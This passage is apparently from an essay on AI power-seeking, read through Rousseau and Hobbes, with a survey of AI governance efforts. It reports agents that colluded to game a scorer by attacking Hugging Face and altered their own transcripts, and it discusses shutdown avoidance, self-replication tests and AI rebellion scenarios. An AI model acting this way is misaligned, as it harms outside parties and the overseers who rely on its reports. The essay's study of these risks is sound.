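Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They describe the world as a finite set of situations with possible moves between them. A *reward function* gives each situation a number for how good it is for the agent. They ask which moves are best under most reward functions.

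Suppose an agent can either let somebody switch it off permanently or stay on and settle in whichever of two rooms it prefers. If we draw the reward for each of the three states at random between 0 and 1, the average reward is 1/2 for being off and 2/3 for the better of the two rooms. For a patient agent, being off is the best choice one time in three. With nine rooms, it would be the best choice one time in ten.

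Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* if it acts perfectly, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit, and the average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. In the example, being off has a power of 1/2, and a position from which the agent can reach either room and stay there has a power of 2/3.

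The theorem compares two states, A and B, where A offers every option that B does, apart from a change of labels, and perhaps more. Whatever we believe about the agent's rewards, at least as many ways of reshuffling them among the states give A more power than B as give it less. A companion result shows that moving towards the larger set of options is usually best. Most reward functions therefore favour staying on, since being switched off leaves the agent no options.

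The proof assumes a finite world, an agent that makes no mistakes, and equal weight for every reshuffling of the rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, later relaxed the second assumption, extending the result to many agents that choose imperfectly. "Power" here also means having options, regardless of how many others have, so an agent that gains one option has more power even if its neighbour gains ten. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it.

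### What Gallow and Thorstad object to

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. In another of his examples, a system's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to develop new technology would only delay the milk.

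Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. He finds weak tendencies towards choices that leave less to luck, that preserve the agent's desires, and that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, technology or resources. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that a rational agent need not keep its goals.

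A defender of Bostrom can reply that people do not choose goals at random. Companies want more sales, more discoveries and more working software, and resources help with all of these. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that nearly any goal would lead a system to seek resources. The danger then depends on which goals people try to give their systems and how well they succeed.

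Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. He thinks arguments for catastrophe need the last claim but usually support only the first. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

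Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor because they may care a little about foreigners. Rousseau would have answered that caring a little does not help if the state is expanding out of fear. Fazal's count of state deaths supports both sides, since most states survived but many did not.

Thorstad also attacks the theorem's counting method. Suppose designers replace the off state with a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, made up of many harmless states in which it counts sheep. With 18 such states and two rooms, a Dreamland state would be best in 90 per cent of random draws, so by the theorem's reasoning most agents would go there and do no harm. If we reply that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states was never good evidence about what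 an agent would choose.

He adds that most reshufflings of a person's values would be terrible, but that this tells us little about the person. If someone helps an old lady across the street, it was not luck that they didn't want to rob her, and they would not become more likely to harm her if we thought of more possible crimes.

The best answer I know of in this literature comes from Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár.

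*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) counts only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that an agent with one of these goals will probably avoid being shut down if given the choice in a new situation. This answers the complaint that the theorem ignores training. However, the theorem still treats the remaining goals as roughly equally likely, and training may favour the one the designers intended, which experiments would have to test.

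### Goals that can be fully met

A *bounded goal* can be fully met with limited resources. Suppose one agent needs 10 units of some resource and has no use for more, while another gains the same amount from every additional unit. Each can keep what it has or try to seize all one million units that exist, ending up with nothing if it fails.

| Agent | Its situation | Tries to seize everything if its chance of success is above |
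|---|---|---|
| Needs only 10 units | Has 10, and they are safe | No chance is high enough |
| Needs only 10 units | Has 10, with a 30% risk of losing them all | 70% |
| Needs only 10 units, and each one counts equally | Has 6, and they are safe | 60% |
| Always gains from another unit | Has 10, and they are safe | 0.001% |

The last agent gambles at almost any odds, because one chance in a hundred of a million units is worth 10,000 units to it. The satisfied agent has nothing to gain. But Rousseau's argument applies again in the second row. A bounded goal removes an agent's desire to grow, but not its fear of loss. An agent with modest wants may therefore still try to seize everything if it expects to lose what it has, just as Hobbes's modest men enlarge their power because of their neighbours.

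A bounded goal also leaves an agent some reason to take more. An agent that wants only 10 units, and is 99.9 per cent sure of having them, could make itself slightly surer by controlling everything around it. It would try this only if its chance of success were above 99.9 per cent, so a bounded goal protects others well against weak agents but poorly against overwhelmingly strong ones.

The third row suggests a precaution. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* that developers should consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences when this takes few resources and the system has not behaved dangerously. He argues that refusal needlessly turns a cooperative relationship into a hostile one.

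Forethought proposes something between the two kinds of agent. Developers would train AI systems to be *risk-averse*, so that each further dollar is worth less to them than the last. In its main example, *w* dollars are worth 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*), so $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth 1. If such a system sees a 50 per cent chance that a rebellion would succeed and a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $394, it does slightly better by cooperating. Paid as a steady wage, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. A system that valued every dollar equally would need a promise of more than half the universe to cooperate.

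In Rousseau's terms, this training would give an artificial body something like a natural limit, because the system would have hardly any use for more than a few hundred dollars.

The proposal works only if the system thinks payment more likely than successful rebellion. If it is 90 per cent sure of winning and 80 per cent sure of being paid, no sum is large enough. The system might also cooperate only until its chances of winning improve. Forethought hopes that weaker systems, while they can still be paid, would help people make later ones safe.

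Risk aversion could also lead an agent to seize control. Like one of Rousseau's states, an agent that cares greatly about safety might do so to prevent disasters. Forethought replies that such an agent values softening a disaster almost as much as preventing it, and that its pay would let it soften one. This is reassuring only if the agent expects to receive and spend the pay even when disaster strikes.

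### Training AI systems to avoid large gambles

Nobody can safely let an AI system practise on real chances to seize the world, so developers would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small language model in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option in about 2 per cent of hypothetical cases with astronomically large prizes. After training on low stakes, it did so in about 70 per cent with the best methods and 39 per cent with the worst. The researchers concluded that this was not yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe.

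Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They described a risk-averse character, with sentences such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as though they were always given this description. The training did not use the test's format. After training, two models from Google's Gemma family matched versions that were given the description, while two from Alibaba's Qwen family changed much less on the standard test. On altered versions of the test, however, the best Qwen models did better than models trained on the original format. The larger Gemma model became too cautious about gambles it should have accepted.

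Teaching a model to refuse bad gambles does not seem to reduce its appetite for gain. As a side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, but their answers to questions about seeking power changed only modestly, and their answers about seeking wealth hardly changed. These results come from questionnaires and imaginary offers, though, and a model might behave differently if it could really take the money.

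### Self-replication tests and the attack on Hugging Face

RepliBench, a set of tests published in April 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures abilities that an AI system would need to copy itself, such as obtaining resources and keeping a copy running. The best of the five systems tested succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 kinds of task, but on only 9 of the 20 when given the hardest version of each. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, though they were improving quickly. It later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

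These tests concern Rousseau's fifth step, whether an artificial body can grow. They show little about whether a system would try to grow without being told to, because the testers assigned the tasks. Systems have improved since 2025, so the results probably understate what the newest ones can do.

An incident in July 2026 offers better evidence about motives. The American company OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research studied the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately were in contact, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the automatic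 scorer worked. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

This looks much more like overreach in a task than an appetite for growth. A passing score is a bounded goal, and the agents resemble the agent in the table that has less than it needs. They might have had much less motive to overreach if they could have reported a task as impossible and still received credit.

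The attack nevertheless supports a modest form of instrumental convergence. The agents sought information, allies and access because these would help them pass, and a trivial goal was enough to make them harm an outside company. The attack also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked an older model, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and took its sensible refusal as a sign that language models understand the limits of their goals. The agents in July recognised that the attack was outside their tasks but joined it anyway.

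One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks. Both can be right, since an agent that tries too hard to finish a task can do great damage even if it has no goal of growing.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is some evidence that separate instances can act as one body. But the agents came from several different models, so shared weights cannot fully explain this behavior.

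METR's evidence about motives has gaps. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they called often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. The agents under investigation had also made small changes to about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. Activity died down after many of these agents' runs ended, so the investigators cannot tell from the records whether agents that had got a passing score would have stopped there.

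## Federation, balance of power and a single authority as limits

Distance and cost once limited the growth of states, but those limits have given way several times. Nobody can train a state to want only a little, as developers can try to do with an AI system. If nature does not limit artificial bodies, people have to limit them. Rousseau considered a balance among rival powers, leagues of small states, and a federation of all Europe with a court and an army.

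### The balance of Europe

In the *Abstract*, his summary of the abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan, Rousseau argued that no prince could conquer Europe. A prince who raised a larger army than all the others together would ruin himself. If he trained his troops better, he would have fewer of them, and his rivals would soon copy the training. A sudden attack would run into fortresses or famine, and a slow advance would give his enemies time to unite. Two or three princes acting together would still have less than half of Europe behind them, and they would quarrel over the spoils.

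The *Abstract* seems to contradict the manuscript on war, where inequality can grow until one state has absorbed the rest. The two texts agree if the *Abstract* describes Europe as it happened to be in the 1750s. Rousseau wrote that mountains, seas and rivers seemed to have fixed the number and size of its nations. In the middle lay the loose empire of the German states, which he called the Germanic Body. It was too strong to conquer, and its constitution left it without the means or the will to conquer others.

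Those circumstances lasted less than fifty years. Rousseau had allowed that a conqueror might succeed if he appeared suddenly with an army of unexpected strength. In 1793 revolutionary France began to conscript soldiers on a scale no king had attempted. The German empire ended in 1806, and by 1810 Napoleon dominated most of the continent. A coalition defeated him, but only after more than twenty years of war, which fits the mixed record of balancing elsewhere. A country with a sudden lead in AI might surprise its neighbours in the same way.

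Rousseau argued that even a working balance of power does not stop wars. It kept every large state alive, but their armies went on ravaging the land. He compared the shocks between the powers to waves, which constantly disturb the surface of the sea without changing its level.

### Leagues of small states

Rousseau was a citizen of Geneva, a republic of some twenty thousand people, and he preferred small states, though a large neighbour could conquer them. In the *Abstract* he wrote that a federal government "combines the advantages of the small and the large State", and he named the Swiss and the Dutch among the best examples. In *Émile* (1762) he described leagues that would leave each state in control of its internal affairs and arm it against any unjust attacker. He never published a full account of federation. The comte d'Antraigues, an acquaintance, claimed in 1790 to have destroyed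 a manuscript on the subject that Rousseau had given him.

Suppose that ten republics, each with a strength of 10, border a kingdom with a strength of 80. The kingdom could defeat any one of them, but a league of all ten would be stronger than the kingdom, and each republic would still be small enough for its citizens to know their rulers. By Rousseau's own reasoning, however, the king would then have a stronger neighbour and could feel safe only if the league were unable to attack, as Rousseau thought the Germanic Body was. A league that acts only when all its members consent will rarely start a war, but it may also be slow to help a member under attack.

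A league against outsiders does not keep the peace among its own members. Nikolakakis mentions Switzerland as a peaceful country outside the struggle for power, one that seems not to have posed a problem for Rousseau's theory. But the Swiss cantons, which had no common government, fought each other over religion and power in 1656 and 1712. To prevent such wars, the members need a court and a way to enforce its judgments.

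### Saint-Pierre's federation

Saint-Pierre (1658–1743), a French clergyman, published his plan in several volumes from 1713. According to Classics of Strategy's *“Abstract” and “Judgment” of Saint-Pierre’s Project for Perpetual Peace in Europe*, Rousseau found the work confused and repetitive but feared that refuting it would be dishonourable. He therefore made the best case he could for the plan in the *Abstract* (1761) and kept his own opinion for the *Judgment*, published posthumously in 1782. In the meantime, Voltaire mocked Rousseau for believing in the plan.

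Rousseau argued that a lasting federation must include every important power, be able to make binding laws, have enough force to compel any member, and prevent members from leaving when their interests change. He reduced its constitution to five articles.

1. The sovereigns form a perpetual alliance and send delegates to a permanent assembly, which settles all their disputes.
2. The treaty names the members that have a vote, fixes what each pays, and passes the presidency from one to the next at equal intervals. Rousseau listed nineteen votes, with minor states sharing one.
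3. The federation guarantees each member the territory and the form of government that it has on the day of signing, and all members give up older claims.
4. If a member defies the assembly, prepares for war or makes a hostile treaty, the others attack it together, at common expense, until it submits and pays the costs.
5. The assembly can pass measures by a bare majority for five years, and permanently by three-quarters. Only a unanimous vote can change the five articles.

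The fourth article covers preparation as well as attack, so the other members can act before a rebel grows strong. The second article addresses the complaint that princes would lose their independence. Rousseau argued that depending on a rival is quite different from depending on a body that a prince belongs to and will lead in turn. He thought the German emperor, whose office was permanent, was bound to encroach on the other German princes, but that a rotating president could not.

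Vaughan thought the plan for a European federation would fail because of its army. The soldiers would come from the member states, and he saw no chance that they would fight their own countrymen on the orders of a European assembly. An army of machines would avoid this difficulty, but it would also remove the check that soldiers provide by refusing to fight, and whoever controlled the machines could use them against every member.

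The third article has a cost that Rousseau noticed. A federation that protects every existing government protects the bad ones from their own subjects.

### Why princes would refuse

In the *Judgment* Rousseau accepted that the plan would benefit every prince and every people. He wrote that if the federation existed for a single day, it would last for ever, because experience would convince its members of its benefits. But he thought the princes who would then defend it with all their might would resist any attempt to create it.

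Rousseau thought princes would reject a federation partly because they mistake their apparent interest for their real one. A prince's real interest lies in peace, but he sees it in his independence, and he overrates his chances in war because he trusts his own cleverness. Princes also care about relative power, so a benefit they all share does not tempt them. Rousseau added that the federation could not protect princes from rebellion for long unless it also protected subjects from tyranny, and no sovereign would accept being "forced to be just" at home.

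These reasons are hard to reconcile with his claim that the federation would last. If a prince only feared that the others would break their word, a working federation would reassure him and give him good reason to defend it. But a prince who wanted above all to be stronger than his neighbours would keep looking for a way out. For the federation to last, experience would have to change what princes want as well as what they believe, and Rousseau does not explain how it would.

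Rousseau argued that since princes would not agree to a federation, somebody would have to compel them. His example was Henry IV of France, who he believed had planned a Christian commonwealth of Europe. In Rousseau's account, Henry prepared through fifteen years of peace, until he could keep sixty thousand men in the field for six years without a new tax. He promised Milan to the Duke of Savoy, Naples to the pope and freedom to the Dutch, and told only his minister Sully the whole design. France was to take no land, but it would be the strongest state in Europe once the allies had divided the Habsburg possessions. An assassin killed Henry in 1610, before the war could begin. Historians now think that Sully largely invented the grand design in his memoirs, so it is poor evidence that such a plan could have worked.

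Classics of Strategy describes Rousseau's hope as one of "benevolent hegemony", in which a dominant state would found the federation for its own advantage. Rousseau drew back from this hope, concluding that only a revolution could establish a federation, which might "do more harm in a moment than it would guard against for ages".

Whether a federation would prevent more harm than its founding caused depends on the period considered. Suppose that rivalry carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year and that a federation would cut this to 0.1 per cent. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 per cent with rivalry and 5 per cent with the federation. The federation would then be worth founding if doing so carried a one-time risk of catastrophe of up to about 36 per cent. Over ten years, that limit falls to about 9 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, and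 a ruler who wanted an excuse for a war of unification could easily choose convenient ones.

Later history counts against Rousseau's claim that only force can found a federation. Six European governments signed a treaty in 1951 to pool their coal and steel, and their union grew by consent. Its members mostly obey its court, though it has no army to compel them, and Britain left peacefully in 2020. But the founders had just lived through the worst war in history, and American troops protected them from the Soviet Union, so their position was very different from that of Rousseau's princes. The American states also united by consent, in the 1780s, but when eleven of them tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the war that kept them in killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

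Hoffmann thought that Rousseau's other remedy, the good republic of *The Social Contract*, offered an escape from international disorder but did not solve it. A well-governed small state may be less likely to start wars, but its neighbours may still attack it.

### One authority over dangerous AI

Hobbes did not call for a ruler over kings. Two of his reasons were that states are sturdy and that they protect their subjects. Nikolakakis finds a third, that states have an interest in avoiding wars of annihilation because such wars would weaken their subjects' obedience. Sufficiently dangerous AI would undermine all three. If a system could design a pandemic virus, a small state or a company that had it could do terrible harm to the largest state, much as Hobbes's weakest man can kill the strongest. Border garrisons would not protect subjects from the virus. An accident could also cause such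 harm even if every government wanted to keep its wars limited.

One can argue for a single authority over advanced AI from Hobbes's premises. Each developer fears that another will build it first, so each hurries and takes fewer precautions. All would be safer if all held back, but none can rely on the rest, and Hobbes held that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". They therefore need a power above them that can inspect every large data centre and punish whoever breaks the rules. Bostrom made a related argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some inventions might be so destructive and so easy to use that only very effective policing and global government could contain them. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, while its member states banned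 the work everywhere else.

Rousseau's comparison of states with persons strengthens this argument. If the lack of a ruler is worse for states than for persons, anyone who accepts a ruler over persons has even more reason to accept one over states.

Rousseau's argument also counts against a single authority, because the authority would itself be an artificial body without natural limits. It could grow even if its officials were not greedy. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today and better methods halve that number every year, about 100 chips will be enough in ten years. Inspectors who began with a few dozen data centres would then have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses, and perhaps universities and private houses, just to keep the world as safe as before.

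The best Hobbesian answer is that Rousseau's states grow because they fear their neighbours, and a single authority would have no neighbours to fear. It could stay within its task, and it could be mild because nobody could easily overthrow it. I think this answer works against the seventh step of Rousseau's argument, where a state has to outgrow its neighbours to be safe. It is weaker against his remark that kings also try to make their rule more absolute at home. An authority with no foreign enemies may still fear rebels and secret laboratories, and its subjects would have no other country to flee to and no rival power to appeal to. John Locke made the general point against absolute monarchy in 1689, writing that people would be foolish to guard against polecats and foxes and then consider it safe to be devoured by lions.

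A Hobbesian can accept that a single authority is dangerous and still prefer it to unrestrained rivalry, since a people can survive a tyranny but not its own extinction. That reply is strong if unrestrained rivalry is likely to end in extinction. If the likely result is less severe, such as a run of serious accidents, the reply gives little reason to accept a permanent master.

Federation is meant to avoid this choice, but a federation that controlled advanced AI would be hard to tell from absorption. By Fazal's test of state death, a member of Saint-Pierre's federation survives, because it keeps its government and some troops and hands only part of its foreign policy to an assembly in which it votes. But if the assembly alone had AI systems strong enough to control the strongest member, it could control all the members. The votes and the rotating presidency would then bind the staff who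 run those systems only as long as the staff chose to obey. The founders could divide the systems among sites in different countries so that no one group could use them alone, but this would also make it easier for a member to seize its share and leave.

Governments have faced a smaller version of this choice. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic work, and that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet government refused because it expected its rivals to dominate the authority.

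### Agreed limits on AI

The remaining possibility is an agreement without a common ruler. Whether it lasts depends largely on who enforces it and whether the strongest party would gain by leaving. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3. An agreed ratio meets Rousseau's point about relative power, because no state's share falls. But Japan came to want a larger share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and no state punished it. In 2002 the United States, by then far stronger than Russia, left a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

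Several writers have proposed an international cap on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Compute is easier to check than most things about AI, because the largest training runs need many thousands of chips and as much power as a town. European Union law already treats 10²⁵ operations as a sign that a system may be especially risky, but the developer takes on extra duties and may still train it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, proposed an actual ceiling in *Time* magazine in 2023, one that would come down as training methods improved. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre from the air. His cap would therefore depend on the armies of the strongest states, which is close to the violence that made Rousseau hesitate. Countries would also be strongly tempted to leave, since one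 that broke the cap while others kept it would gain a lead that the others had promised not to close.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow the whole field. Their explanation of why nobody slows first closely resembles Rousseau's account of princes. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet propose a limit to enforce.

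Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, soon went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Anthropic kept competing, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company was racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and so encouraged others to race too.

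Rodriguez (2026) gives the commercial reason in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Each week that a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. OpenAI did pause its largest training run for some weeks in 2026 to tighten security. But in 2025 it had written into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after first confirming that the risks had changed and saying so publicly. Even so, safety rules that can be relaxed when a rival is less careful don't protect anyone from that rival.

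Companies that wanted to slow down together would need a measure of progress that each could check. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed one in November 2026, when it published how well its models had learned to predict text over the years and called on other companies to do the same. But each company would report its own figures, and it could report slow progress at predicting text while improving its models through other kinds of training.

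Companies, unlike states, have a government above them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies promised internal controls on models during training and use, staff to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to review the audits. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". It does not limit how powerful a model a company may train.

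CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the directors' committees meet by then. A company would gain little by leaving, chiefly because staying requires so little. There may also be some hidden enforcement, since the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has been investigating several AI companies and might act against one that promised audits and did not hold them.

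No such agency stands over the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue would have the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other directly of serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

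Rousseau's princes would have understood this reluctance to give up strength, but states can still keep a warning line, because it doesn't require them to give up any. Each side wants to hear about an accident that might spread, and wants the other not to mistake an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963 for similar reasons, while they kept building missiles.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported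 in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control.

The agreement about military decisions would be hard to enforce even if someone had the authority. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector looking at a drone cannot easily tell whether a person approves each strike, and its owner could change the software the next day. A government that expected to lose a war because its human officers were too slow would have a strong reason to make that change.

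Both governments kept competing for chips. On 16 November the American commerce department announced rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rules took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

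Rousseau assumed that a state that restrains itself falls behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this for the United States. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for something to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on the computing power that American companies may use would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China.

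If these estimates are right, the leading country would lose much less by slowing down than a government preoccupied with relative power would fear. The estimates become less reliable the longer a slowdown lasts, because Chinese developers with nothing new to copy would put more effort into their own discoveries. A single American company can't rely on them, because its nearest rivals are other American companies, which may be only weeks behind. They would overtake it if it slowed down alone, so it would need a law that slowed them all.
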